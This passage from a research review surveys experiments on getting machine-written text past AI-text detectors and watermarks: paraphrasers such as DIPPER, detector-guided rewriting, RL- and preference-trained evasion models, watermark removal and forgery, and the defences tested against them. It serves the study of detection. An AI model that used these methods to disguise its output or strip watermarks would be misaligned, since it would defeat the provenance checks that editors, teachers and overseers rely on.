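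### The same paraphraser against newer detectors

Three years later, Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, ran DIPPER once over texts from RAID, a public collection with 11 language models and eight kinds of writing. They tested nine detectors, and four of them show the range of results:

| Detector | AUROC, before | AUROC, after | Caught at 1% false positives, before | Caught at 1% false positives, after |
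|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 74% | 68% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (with GPT-2 XL) | 0.763 | 0.907 | 58% | 53% |
| Average log-probability | 0.752 | 0.693 | 21% | 6% |
| RADAR | 0.874 | 0.857 | 24% | 21% |

AUROC rose for five of the nine detectors, yet all nine caught fewer machine texts at 1% false positives. These results are compatible because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, not only the one that gives 1% false positives. To illustrate the two measures, suppose that of 100 human texts, 50 score 0.3, 49 score 0.5 and one scores 0.9. Of 100 machine texts, 74 score 0.95 and 26 score 0.2. A threshold of 0.7 flags 1% of the human texts and 74% of the machine texts. AUROC is also 0.74, because 74 machine texts score above every human text and the other 26 score below every human text.

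Rewording now raises those 26 texts to 0.6 and lowers six of the others to 0.6. The detection rate falls to 68%, but AUROC rises to 0.997 because 0.6 is higher than the scores of all but one of the human texts.

Something similar probably happened on RAID. Binoculars ranked all of ChatGPT's texts above the human ones, but it ranked texts from MPT, an older model, below them more often than not (AUROC 0.430). DIPPER is itself a language model, and its paraphrasing gave all these texts some of its own style. Shill and Nandi found that the scores of the machine texts became more uniform. Texts that had looked human now looked more like machine text, while some of the most obvious machine texts dropped below the threshold.

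They also put the human texts through DIPPER, which is a good check on this explanation. At the threshold that flags 1% of untouched human texts, Binoculars flagged 14% of the paraphrased ones, and one version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%. Binoculars' AUROC on paraphrased machine texts was 0.935 when the human texts were untouched and 0.81 when they were paraphrased too. Part of the improvement therefore came from detecting DIPPER, although much of the original difference between human and machine texts remained.

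The old and new results can both be right, because paraphrasing removes the peak in probability that DetectGPT looks for, while Binoculars doesn't rely on one. Shill and Nandi conclude that "what has expired is not paraphrasing but incidental paraphrasing", and they cite work in which repeated rewording, or a rewriter trained for evasion, still succeeds. Their conclusion is a little generous to the detectors, since a single pass of a paraphraser from 2023 eliminated over two thirds of the log-probability score's detections, and Binoculars missed almost a third of the reworded texts.

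### Whose text the model rewords

In the ARB benchmark, four small open models each reworded their own texts and human ones. They were told only to rewrite the text faithfully, with no mention of detectors or a human style. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars still caught most of the reworded machine texts, but far fewer of the reworded human texts.

Perrone and Romano also measured how much each rewrite changed. By edit distance, the models altered about 60% of the tokens in the human texts and only 35% in their own. The detectors' results could therefore reflect who supplied the content, how much of it was reworded, or both. Separating these effects would take rewrites that change both kinds of text equally. The benchmark also leaves out a common case, in which one model writes the report and a different one rewords it.

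A detector called Raidar has a language model rewrite a text and measures how much changes. If the model leaves most of the text unchanged, a language model probably wrote it.

Binoculars flagged roughly one in seven reworded human texts in ARB, about the same share as in the DIPPER test by Shill and Nandi. The traces that help a detector catch a shirking reviewer's paraphrased report also make it flag reports by honest reviewers who had a model tidy up their English.

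### Asking for a more human style

Some researchers ask a general model, instead of a paraphraser, to make a text sound more human. Baidya and colleagues had a model with 1.5 billion parameters rewrite 200 machine answers from each of their two collections. It rewrote each answer lightly, then the result more heavily. They used five trained networks to compare the answers with human ones.

Light rewriting raised AUROC in nine of the ten comparisons, for example from 0.942 to 0.965 for the ELECTRA network. The exception was DistilBERT, which fell from 0.990 to 0.951 on ChatGPT's answers, although Baidya and colleagues write that there were no exceptions. They think AUROC rose because the small rewriting model added its own patterns to those already there. Shill and Nandi cite a similar result by Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, in which changing the style of machine text raised Binoculars' AUROC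 from 0.79 to 0.92.

After heavy rewriting, AUROC fell in eight of the ten comparisons. On ChatGPT's answers, it fell from about 0.990 to 0.857 for DistilBERT and to 0.962 for RoBERTa. At a threshold of 0.5, the share of these answers detected fell from 99.5% to 67.5% for DistilBERT and from 100% to 91% for RoBERTa.

Baidya and colleagues' error figures suggest that about nine in a hundred of the heavily rewritten answers moved to a RoBERTa score near 0, which means human, while the rest stayed near 1. They interpret the change as a drift towards 0.5, where the detector is unsure. However, the scores were on average 0.093 short of 1, and the average of the squared shortfalls works out at about 0.089. Squaring leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and shrinks everything in between, so the two averages can only be this close if almost every score was near 0 or near 1. Lowering the detection threshold a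 little would therefore not catch the answers that moved.

### Mixed rewriting and combined detectors

*Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports a more varied test by the group behind Fast-DetectGPT. The group collected essays, news, stories and introductions to scientific papers, and had six language models write counterparts. They then changed the machine texts in six ways, using human editors, three commercial humanizers and two kinds of request to a general model. The detectors in the table had to tell the changed texts from human writing.

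| Detector | AUROC, before | AUROC, after | Caught at 1% false positives, before | Caught at 1% false positives, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.916 | 0.629 | 83% | 30% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.913 | 0.627 | 81% | 31% |
| RADAR | 0.838 | 0.729 | 5% | 3% |
| ImBD | 0.962 | 0.821 | 85% | 34% |
| Raidar | 0.929 | 0.911 | 77% | 41% |
| Triospect (with Fast-DetectGPT) | 0.960 | 0.850 | 84% | 44% |

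For some of the same detectors, these losses are far larger than those from one pass of DIPPER. Fast-DetectGPT still detected most of the human-edited texts, even though the editors had to change more than half of each text. It did worst on the output of commercial humanizers, which companies design to get past detectors.

Triospect, the new method in the comparison, relies on the fact that humanizers mostly change a text's wording and keep its content. It has a language model restate the text in plain terms and write another text in the same style about something else. An existing detector scores all three texts, and Triospect combines the scores. Nearly all the improvement on this collection came from the plain restatement. Triospect used examples of the same six kinds of rewriting to learn how to combine the scores, so it may do worse on a humanizer it has no examples of. Even on these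 six kinds, it missed more than half of the rewritten texts at a 1% false positive rate.

An overseer might also combine several detectors. Shportko and Verbitsky (2025), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, tested every combination of Binoculars, a trained RoBERTa network and a set of five simple statistics, such as how much sentence length varies. Using all three gave the best F1 score, 0.806. They then ran 201 machine texts through one commercial humanizer and mixed them with 201 human texts.

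Binoculars alone lost the most, with its F1 score falling from 0.750 to 0.553. Every combination that included it lost more than any that didn't. The full combination fell to 0.672, still the highest score, just ahead of the simple statistics at 0.668. Shportko and Verbitsky see a trade-off between accuracy and resilience. But by the usual formula, a program that flagged all 402 texts would score 0.667, so even the best combination was barely better than that after humanizing. The sample is also small, and the scores from before humanizing come from a much larger set of texts.

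### Training on reworded text

If rewording makes a text unfamiliar to a classifier, the obvious remedy is to train the classifier on reworded texts too. RADAR goes further by training a classifier and a paraphraser against each other. The paraphraser learns to reword machine text so that the classifier labels it human, and the classifier learns to detect the new versions.

This did make RADAR steadier. One pass of DIPPER lowered its detection rate on RAID only from 24% to 21%. In ARB it caught 66.8% of the texts straight from a model and 64.6% after the same model had reworded them, a much smaller drop than for Fast-DetectGPT or Binoculars. But its starting rate ranged from 66.8% in ARB to 5% in the collection of Bao and colleagues, where it could fall by at most 5 points. RADAR's training seems to carry over better to new ways of rewording than to new kinds of text. In ARB it flagged only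 12.2% of the human texts that a model had reworded.

ImBD, a later detector, uses a language model trained on AI-rewritten text. On the mixed rewriting in *Triospect*, its AUROC was 0.821, far above Fast-DetectGPT's 0.627. At 1% false positives, however, ImBD caught 34% of the texts and Fast-DetectGPT caught 31%, so an editor who can tolerate very few false accusations would hardly benefit from ImBD's training.

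Other defences use a paraphraser on the detector's side. *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations* (2024) describes a detector that compares a text's style with a few samples from a known model. The detector performed worse as DIPPER reworded more of the texts. The proposed fix was to paraphrase the samples too, so that a reworded text would have something similar to match. Shill and Nandi tried paraphrasing every text before scoring it, reasoning that an evader can't control the overseer's paraphraser. This lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.81 on ordinary texts and from 0.96 to 0.77 on texts that DIPPER had already reworded, because the overseer's paraphraser hid much of the difference between human and machine text. Triospect also scores a rewritten version, but it keeps the original's score as well, which may be why rewriting helps it.

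Undoing the paraphrase looks more promising. *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion* (2024) describes a model that tries to recover the original wording before the detector scores the text. The test included paraphrases of both human and machine text. Inversion raised Binoculars' AUROC from 0.77 to 0.89 on Reddit posts, and from 0.92 to 0.98 and 0.91 to 0.96 on two other collections. The method must first identify which texts a paraphraser has reworded, and with a cruder test for this, AUROC on the first of those two collections fell from 0.92 to 0.86. An editor would also need the detection rate at 1% false positives, since DIPPER raised Binoculars' AUROC on RAID while reducing the number of texts Binoculars detected.

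## Experiments in which the detector guides the rewriting or the training

None of the rewriters in those experiments learned whether their changes had helped. A rewriter that receives the detector's score can keep the changes that lower it and drop the rest. Researchers have built such rewriters in several ways, but nearly all of them solve a version of the same problem. Let x be the machine text, y a rewritten version, and D(y) the score the detector gives it, with higher scores meaning more machine-like:

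minimize D(y), while the difference in meaning between x and y stays below a limit

The experiments differ in how they measure meaning, how much access they have to the detector, and whether the detector that supplies D is also used later to evaluate the text. An editor would rarely let a reviewer consult the journal's own detector, so it matters a lot whether a text that gets past one detector also gets past others.

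### Steering the wording with a detector's score

SICO, an early method, needed only one open detector and about a dollar of computing. In *Large Language Models can be Guided to Evade AI-Generated Text Detection*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used it to search for a prompt that would make GPT-3.5 write texts with the lowest average machine score from that detector. They then tested the texts on five detectors not used in the search. On Wikipedia-style passages, the guiding detector's AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.239, GPTZero's from 0.779 to 0.290 and DetectGPT's from 0.834 to 0.149. DIPPER, which rewords text without guidance, lowered GPTZero's AUROC only to 0.689.

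The detector's guidance accounts for about half of SICO's effect. Across three of the detectors, average AUROC was 0.844 for GPT-3.5's unaltered passages, 0.585 when Lu and colleagues left out the detector-guided search but kept the rest of the prompt, and 0.292 with full SICO. Human raters found the reworded passages nearly as readable as human ones (3.68 against 3.92 out of 5), but judged that only 82% did what the task asked, compared with 98% of the human ones. The AUROC figures are for detectors as they were in May 2023.

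A detector can also guide a model's choice of each word as it writes. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) had a language model paraphrase machine texts. At each step, they kept whichever of the model's plausible continuations a detector scored as most human. Their main result used OpenAI's larger RoBERTa detector as the guide. The table shows the share of 2,000 machine texts that six style detectors caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

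| Detector | Before | Plain paraphrase | Guided paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large (the guide) | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 18.2% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| MAGE | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| RADAR | 12.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3% | 32.6% | 0.3% |
| GLTR | 17.4% | 4.9% | 0.1% |

Cheng and colleagues report that detection rates fell by an average of 87.88%. This figure is relative, so a detector that goes from catching 16% of texts to catching none counts as a 100% fall. The average includes two watermark tests and the detector that guided the rewriting, but leaving out the guiding detector lowers it only to about 86%. In absolute terms, the five style detectors that did not guide the rewriting caught an average of 31% of the texts before rewriting and 4% after. The most informative result is for the classifier MAGE, which worked well beforehand, because four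 of the six detectors in the table caught fewer than a fifth of the texts even before rewriting.

GPT-4o rated the guided paraphrases somewhat lower than the plain ones, with an average of 4.48 out of 5 compared with 4.75. This difference is small but probably real, because with at least 100 texts in each group, the averages are accurate to within about 0.1. Cheng and colleagues consider it statistically insignificant because the error bars overlap, but those bars show how much individual ratings vary, not how uncertain the averages are.

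Using a detector to choose among finished paraphrases evades detection less well than using it to guide the choice of each word. In *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026), a model wrote four paraphrases of each text. Selecting the one that a detector scored as most human-looking lowered the average detection rate across four detectors from 45% to 22%, at a 1% false positive rate. A single unguided paraphrase lowered it to 28%.

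Access to a strong commercial detector may add even less. Dhingra and Pruthi (2026), in *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, let an agent running on Claude Opus 5 submit its drafts to Pangram 4 up to 15 times for each text. Pangram's average AI score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.774 for the agent's ordinary answers and 0.748 when it could query the detector. Average answer quality fell from 0.871 to 0.817. They tested only 30 texts per task in this condition, so a difference of 0.026 in the AI score means little. They note that Pangram reported the same finding in its own technical report.

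Repeated attempts help little when the drafts resemble each other. The agent's drafts all came from the same model, so they probably all contained whatever Pangram detects in that model's prose. A reviewer who keeps asking one chatbot for new versions may likewise need many attempts to get one past the detector.

### Standing in for a hidden detector

Querying a detector separately for every text is also inefficient. Meng, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *GradEscape*, found that TextFooler, an older program that swaps words according to a detector's answers, needed 500 to 700 queries for a single text. Their own method uses the detector only to train a small rewriting model, which can then reword any number of texts without it.

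GradEscape trains a rewriter using the detector's gradient, which measures how the score would respond to a small change at each point in the text. The rewriter learns to produce text that the detector labels human and that stays close to the original in wording and meaning. Meng and colleagues can compute the gradient directly when they have full access to the detector. If they can only query it, they train a substitute detector to imitate its answers and use the substitute's gradient. With 2,000 queries, the rewriter reached about 90% of the evasion rate it achieved with full access.

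GradEscape's rewriting model has 139 million parameters, yet it evaded detectors more often than DIPPER, which has 11 billion, on all four of the text collections Meng and colleagues tested. DIPPER has no information about which changes will help it evade detection, so it has to change the whole text, while GradEscape can leave most of it unchanged. But the comparison favours light editing, because Meng and colleagues held every rewriter to a score of 0.9 on ROUGE, a measure of how much wording two texts share, and DIPPER's strength is thorough rewording.

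They also tested GradEscape on two commercial detectors. With $10 worth of queries, an average of 61.7% of the rewritten texts passed. Because more than a third still failed, the method is risky for a reviewer submitting a single report but quite effective for someone posting thousands of fake product reviews.

### Training a model against the score

A rewriter becomes unnecessary if the model that writes the text learns to avoid detection itself. Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, had Llama-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, write two continuations of the same opening. They asked a detector which one looked more human and trained the model to prefer that one. The method is direct preference optimization, which developers normally use to teach a model which answers people like. Here the detector replaces the people. Training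 maximizes:

average human score − β · KL(trained model, original model)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and β sets how strongly training penalizes this change. A large β keeps the model's writing close to the original, so it can evade the detector only a little, while a small β lets the model do almost anything that raises the human score.

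With a moderate β, less than a day of training lowered the AUROC of OpenAI's larger RoBERTa detector from 0.84 to 0.63. The trained model's perplexity on human web text rose only from 8.7 to 9.0, so it had lost little of its general ability. GPT-4 slightly preferred the trained model's texts to the original model's, while human raters preferred the original's by about the same margin. With a smaller β, AUROC fell to 0.28, but perplexity rose to 11.7 and GPT-4 preferred the trained model's texts only 41% of the time.

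Training against GPTZero shows where this leads. With the smallest β, GPTZero's AUROC fell to 0.06, meaning that it nearly always ranked the model's texts as more human than real human texts. The printed sample opens like a scientific abstract, with what neuroimaging evidence suggests, and before the sentence is over it has turned to two lost British battalions at Singapore. GPTZero considered this very human. (Nicks and colleagues' figures for GPTZero need some caution, because two of their tables give 0.57 and 0.16 for what appears to be the same, more tightly constrained model.)

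Fewer than 10,000 queries were enough to make a clear difference, and for the commercial detectors these usually cost less than $150. The training also carried over to new tasks. A chat model trained with a detector's scores on ChatGPT's answers to general requests, but not on essays, lowered the RoBERTa detector's AUROC on essays from 0.83 to 0.43.

Nicks and colleagues' classroom test is closest to the situation of a real overseer. They tested creative writing, which some guides recommend to teachers as hard to delegate to AI. For the detector, they used Originality, the most robust commercial one in their earlier tests. At a 1% false positive rate, Originality caught 89% of the texts from an untrained 7-billion-parameter chat model. It caught 32% after the model had been trained for two hours and 23% after another round, when AUROC was still 0.71.

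Ranganath and Ramesh used reinforcement learning to train StealthRL, a 4-billion-parameter rewriting model, against two detectors at once. They rewarded it for low scores from RoBERTa-Large and Fast-DetectGPT and, much less, for keeping the meaning. StealthRL then reworded each of 14,656 machine texts once, without consulting any detector. The average detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 45.0% to 2.4%. The rate fell from 36.7% to 0.2% for Binoculars and from 84.3% to 8.9% for MAGE, neither of which was used in training.

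StealthRL's rewrites also lost much of the original meaning. Ranganath and Ramesh had a language model estimate the probability that the original implies the rewrite and that the rewrite implies the original, and took the lower of the two. This score averaged 0.967 for plain paraphrases and 0.316 for StealthRL's. An LLM judge rated StealthRL's quality 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for plain paraphrases. A reviewer who used StealthRL might get past those detectors with a report that no longer makes the original's criticisms. AuthorMist, a similar rewriter trained against a single detector, kept much more of the meaning (0.829) but lowered average detection only to 20.3%.

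Other training methods give mixed results. *HUMPA* (2025), as Perrone and Romano describe it, uses a small preference-tuned model to shift a larger model's word probabilities as it writes, and the effect carries over between academic disciplines and languages. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) tests detectors on Llama and Gemma models after preference tuning changed their writing style. Detector performance fell by an average of 5 percentage points on scientific abstracts from either model, and by 35 on news texts from Llama. Detectors found the tuned Gemma harder to identify than Llama, but people found it easier, so text with a low detector score may still seem machine-written to a human reader.

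### Why success carries over to some detectors and not others

Cheng and colleagues suggest that evasion transfers between detectors because all good detectors must avoid false positives and so converge on the same model of human writing. A text that passes one detector has moved closer to human writing, so it should pass the others too. Some of their evidence is consistent with this explanation. Their guided paraphrases had an average perplexity of 14.3, close to the 15.0 of human texts, while plain paraphrases averaged 9.3.

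Rewriting often pushes a detector's AUROC far below 0.5, whereas every detector's AUROC would be near 0.5 if the rewritten texts had become like human ones. StealthRL lowered Binoculars' AUROC from 0.705 to 0.055. Reversing the scores gives an AUROC of 0.945, so the total variation distance between StealthRL's texts and human ones must be at least 0.67. By this score, the rewriting made the texts easier to distinguish from human writing. They became more surprising than human writing, with their average perplexity rising from 27 to 149. An overseer could also flag texts that are far too surprising, though this would cause some false alarms on eccentric human writers.

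A simpler explanation is that detectors share weaknesses when they measure similar things. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both compare how surprising a text is with how surprising it would be expected to be, so training a model to evade one should also help it evade the other. Nicks and colleagues' results can test this, because they trained a separate model against each of six open detectors and then ran all six on every model's output.

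| Detector the model trained against | AUROC of that detector afterwards | Median AUROC of all six afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.80 |
| Log-probability | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| DetectGPT | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Log-rank | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| DetectLLM | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Training against DetectGPT gave the lowest median, but it mainly lowered the scores of related detectors. DetectLLM, which also rephrases a text slightly and measures the change, fell from 0.82 to 0.54. Neither RoBERTa classifier fell, and the larger one rose from 0.84 to 0.87. Training against the larger RoBERTa classifier lowered the smaller one from 0.78 to 0.55 and left DetectGPT at 0.81. Log-rank is the main exception, since training against it lowered the scores of both RoBERTa classifiers.

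Nicks and colleagues found a different pattern. The log-probability detector was easy to defeat, and defeating it did little to defeat the others. They conclude that a detector is strong if it is hard to optimize against, and that beating a strong detector transfers best to others because it relies on features that any accurate detector needs. This is plausible, but it rests on five of the six open detectors, since they set DetectGPT aside as an outlier. The commercial detector Sapling doesn't fit either, because it was the hardest to optimize against, going from 0.75 to 0.74, yet training against it left the other detectors' median almost unchanged.

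Transfer from open to commercial detectors was also uneven. Nicks and colleagues report that training against RoBERTa-Large lowered the AUROC of commercial detectors by 0.15 on average. Averaging the figures in their table gives a drop of about 0.075, nearly all of it due to Originality, whose AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.69. Originality's developers use a network similar to RoBERTa. GPTZero and Sapling became slightly better at detecting the trained model.

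In 2026, Xu and colleagues tested StealthRL's released model against GPTZero and Pangram. It did not achieve a useful balance between evasion and preserving meaning on either detector. StealthRL had almost eliminated detection by Binoculars even though it wasn't trained against it, so GPTZero and Pangram must respond to something else. In Xu and colleagues' own experiments, the commercial detectors classified text from base models as human. When an instruction-tuned model was trained further on ordinary web pages, its continuations regained much of the human score that instruction tuning had removed. The detectors therefore seem to respond to traces of the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Training a model to lower its scores on open detectors doesn't necessarily remove those traces.

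Xu and colleagues then used this idea to build a rewriter that needs no detector. They had a model paraphrase human passages, then trained a second model, usually a base model, to make the original human wording as probable as possible given the paraphrase. Applying the rewriter to machine text up to ten times in a row raised the human scores from both GPTZero and Pangram, and balanced evading detection with preserving meaning better than StealthRL or DIPPER. Training only the model's final layer, which converts its internal state into word probabilities, worked much less well, so the detectors probably don't rely on a short list of suspicious words.

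The meaning drifts with each round, and an automatic judge may miss the changes. In one example from Xu and colleagues, both detectors give a news story about police officers and a sandcastle a 100% probability of being human-written after ten rounds. The judge scores it 9 out of 10 for preserving the meaning, but the rewriting has moved an event from 2016 to November 2018 and added a quotation in which the police are "appalled".

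Dhingra and Pruthi retested Xu and colleagues' rewriter on Pangram 4, a newer version of the detector, using four tasks: writing stories, answering from a document, giving health advice and following precise instructions. The table gives averages over the four tasks, on scales from 0 to 1.

| How the text was produced | Pangram's AI score | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own answers | 0.774 | 0.871 |
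| Agent asked to sound human | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| Agent with 15 detector queries per text | 0.748 | 0.817 |
| Reworded by DIPPER | 0.767 | 0.416 |
| Xu and colleagues' rewriter, 5 rounds | 0.516 | 0.425 |
| Xu and colleagues' rewriter, 10 rounds | 0.437 | 0.371 |
| Agent drawing mostly on a base model's text | 0.245 | 0.831 |

The rewriter lowered Pangram's score, but it ruined many of the answers. The share of document-based answers that the document fully supported fell from 82% to 2.5% after five rounds. The rewriting damaged stories much less, but their average Pangram score was still 0.728 after ten rounds.

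The last row is Dhingra and Pruthi's own method, in which the agent decides what to say but takes up to 90% of its words from a base model or the user's material. It kept most of the quality and cut the score by more than two thirds, at up to 30 times the usual cost per text. The largest reductions in the table all come from methods that never queried Pangram. At present, knowing what kind of text a detector fails to recognize seems to help evasion more than having a handful of its scores.

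*Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) describes a contest entry designed to get model-written text past unseen detectors. The team trained its model by reinforcement learning against a stand-in detector from an earlier round. High evasion rates could come from simpler language alone, without elaborate imitation of how people write. Simplifying a referee report might remove the technical detail that made it useful.

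### What the defender gains by training on attacks

A detector's developer can collect evasive texts and train on them, as Lu and colleagues did for SICO. They trained a second detector on 5,000 SICO texts and 5,000 human ones, ran it alongside an existing detector and used the higher machine score. AUROC rose from 0.332 to 0.762 on reworded Wikipedia-style passages and fell only from 0.848 to 0.842 on ordinary machine text. A single detector trained on both kinds of text became worse at recognizing ordinary machine text, so they kept the two detectors separate.

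The SICO texts in this test came from prompts that the second detector hadn't seen, but the method was the same, so the gain is evidence about an attack that the defender already knows. RADAR, which is trained against a paraphraser from the start, handled plain paraphrasing better than guided paraphrasing in Cheng and colleagues' test. Plain paraphrasing raised its AUROC from 0.767 to 0.881. Under guided paraphrasing, its AUROC was 0.768, and detection at 1% false positives fell by about two thirds. RADAR lost proportionally less than the other five style detectors, but it had caught only 12.4% of the texts before the rewriting.

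The most favourable result for defenders comes from Pangram Labs, a company that sells a detector. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) attacked a detector of their own. From a wider survey of humanizers, they took humanized texts that the detector had mistaken for human writing. They trained GPT-4o to turn the original machine texts into these humanized versions, then used it to reword 2,000 new texts. The detector still caught 93.2% of them at its default threshold, and 100% at the threshold for 5% false positives. The rewriting also damaged the texts, which GPT-4o judged more fluent than the originals only 14% of the time.

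This attack was fairly mild, because Masrour and colleagues trained the rewriter only once, on past successes. StealthRL, by contrast, let its rewriter try new texts, receive scores and improve. Masrour and colleagues also trained theirs through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Xu and colleagues later found that their method, which worked on open models, failed on GPT-4.1-nano when they applied it through the same kind of service. They suspect that the service leaves the traces of assistant training in place. The detector may therefore have withstood the attack partly because GPT-4o was a poor choice of rewriter. Masrour and colleagues also don't give the result at 1% false positives, which an editor would want.

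Training on humanized text improved the detector, but the size of the gain depends on the threshold. At the default thresholds, a version without this training caught 73% of humanized texts and the final version caught 97%, but false positives also rose from 0.27% to 3.4%. When both versions were set to 5% false positives, they caught 95.7% and 98.3%. Most of the gain at the default thresholds therefore came from the final version flagging more text of all kinds, including human text.

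Masrour and colleagues also ran human texts through the humanizers and labelled the results human, so that the detector would learn to ignore the humanizers' own traces. This would help honest authors. Without these examples, the detector caught slightly fewer humanized machine texts (96.8% at a 5% false positive rate). Training on every humanizer they could find, including those that produce nonsense, raised the false positive rate at the default threshold to 6%.

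A defender can also disrupt an attack without knowing which attack was used. When Meng and colleagues had a language model paraphrase every text before detection, GradEscape's evasion rate fell to 20%. Shill and Nandi had found that the same step made Fast-DetectGPT worse. The two results are compatible because paraphrasing removes both the small, well-placed edits that GradEscape depends on and the original wording that a likelihood detector depends on. Meng and colleagues attribute their detectors' weakness to differences in style between the human and machine texts in the training data, and paraphrasing every text with the same model evens out those differences.

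Retraining the detector isn't guaranteed to work, since an attacker can retrain too. *Stochastic Parrots Looking for Stochastic Parrots* (Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Guerraoui, 2023) studies an attacker who has the detector's human reference texts and its outputs. This attacker could keep a new detector from learning to tell the attacker's texts from human ones, even when the defender had all of the attacker's texts, correctly labelled. The attacker in this study has much more access than a reviewer would have to a commercial detector, whose training data is secret.

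Lu and colleagues think defenders have the long-run advantage because they can restrict access to their detectors. Nicks and colleagues doubt that restriction can work when a few thousand queries are enough for an attack, and they advise against relying on detectors at all. The later experiments support each of them in part. Pangram has held up against an agent with 15 queries per text, but none of these studies tested a modern training method with several thousand queries to Pangram 4. Limiting queries would at least make such an attack harder.

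It would not work against rewriters that never query the detector. To counter those, Dhingra and Pruthi urge detector companies to train on text from base models, which Masrour and colleagues had deliberately left out because it was lower quality and few people used it. Pangram may already be improving on this kind of text. Its previous version gave an average AI score of 0.052 to the answers that Dhingra and Pruthi's agent assembled, and Pangram 4 gives them 0.242.

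## Experiments on watermarks and stored outputs

A company that runs a language model can check whether the model wrote a text without relying on style. It can add a pattern, called a watermark, to the words as the model writes, or it can store every answer and search for a match later. In the 2023 experiments, both methods worked almost perfectly on unchanged text. Rewording makes both less reliable, but it affects watermarks more than matching.

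### How a word-list watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposed a scheme that much later work builds on or attacks. Before the model picks each token, a program combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random to anyone without the key. The program then makes every green token somewhat more likely, but the model can still pick a red one where no green one fits.

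A tester needs the key but not the model. The tester rebuilds the list for each token, counts the green tokens and compares the count with what chance would give:

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count in unmarked text.

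Suppose a referee report has 200 tokens and half the vocabulary is green at each token. Unmarked text would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.1. The tester finds 130, so z is 30/7.1, or about 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high. The reviewer then has the report reworded, and the count falls to 108. This lowers z to about 1.1, and roughly one unmarked text in seven would score at least that high. An editor who accepts 1% false positives would flag only reports with at least 117 green tokens, so the reworded report passes.

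This false-positive rate is calculated rather than measured on a sample of human writing. Non-native speakers are no more likely than anyone else to use green words by chance, which is an advantage over style detectors. However, the calculation treats tokens as independent, so if a text repeats a phrase that contains green words by chance, those words are counted again with each repetition.

Rewording weakens the watermark so much because each green list depends on the previous token. Changing one word disrupts the check on that word and the next, so changing every other word disrupts every check. The Unigram watermark, from *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2024), uses the same green list for every token, which makes it provably twice as robust to edits.

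A fixed list is probably also easier to learn. Even with changing lists, Sadasivan and colleagues estimated the green words that follow 181 common words by querying a watermarked model a million times. With those estimates, a person could write sentences by hand that the detector classified as machine text, so a watermark can incriminate someone who never used the model. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.013, meaning it nearly always ranked the forgeries as more machine-like than the model's own watermarked text.

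A longer text can offset some of the signal lost to paraphrasing. In the reworded report, 54% of the tokens are green, so z equals 0.08·√T. It would reach the 1% threshold at about 850 tokens and return to 4.2 at about 2,800. Real paraphrases can leave more of the signal than that. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* reports that, after strong paraphrasing by people, the detector needed 800 tokens on average to find the watermark at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000.

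### One paraphrase and several

The watermark detector held up best of the five detectors that Krishna and colleagues tested with DIPPER. It identified all the marked GPT-2 XL texts before rewording, 97.1% after the lightest rewording and 57.2% after the heaviest.

Sadasivan and colleagues repeatedly paraphrased 300-token news passages generated by a watermarked version of OPT-13B. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught 99.8% of the original passages. One round of paraphrasing with DIPPER lowered this to 80.7%, and one round with the chat model Llama-2-7B lowered it to 54.6%. Two rounds with either paraphraser brought it below 50%, and five rounds brought it below 20%. After repeated paraphrasing, the detector did about as well as random guessing on passages of 50 or 100 tokens.

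These paraphrases lost some of the original meaning, according to crowdworkers' ratings. A rewriter with access to the detector can lose less by stopping at whichever round gets the lowest detection score. With a smaller OPT model, that choice cut the detection rate to 4.0%.

Krishna and colleagues note that the paraphraser must not add the same watermark, or the new text will be marked too. This was easy to arrange in 2023. Today a reviewer who asks one company's chatbot to reword a report written by another company's chatbot may remove one watermark and add a different one.

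### SynthID-Text and other newer schemes

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, uses a knockout tournament instead of a green list. The model draws several candidate words from its usual probabilities, and numbers computed from the key and the preceding words determine which one wins. The winners tend to have high numbers, which a tester with the key can verify. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the version in Claude as changing only the source of the randomness. Where only one word is right, as after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", that word carries no watermark. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark and a complete rewrite to remove it.

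Independent tests of SynthID-Text are less informative than they look. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrasing erased the watermark from 58 of the 59 texts in which it had been detected, but those 59 were only 20% of the marked texts. Most of the others were classed as "uncertain", one of three results that Google's open detector can return. The experiment used a research toolkit's configuration, and Google's own system may do better. The study also cites a separate test in which SynthID's detection rate was 49.8% after paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation.

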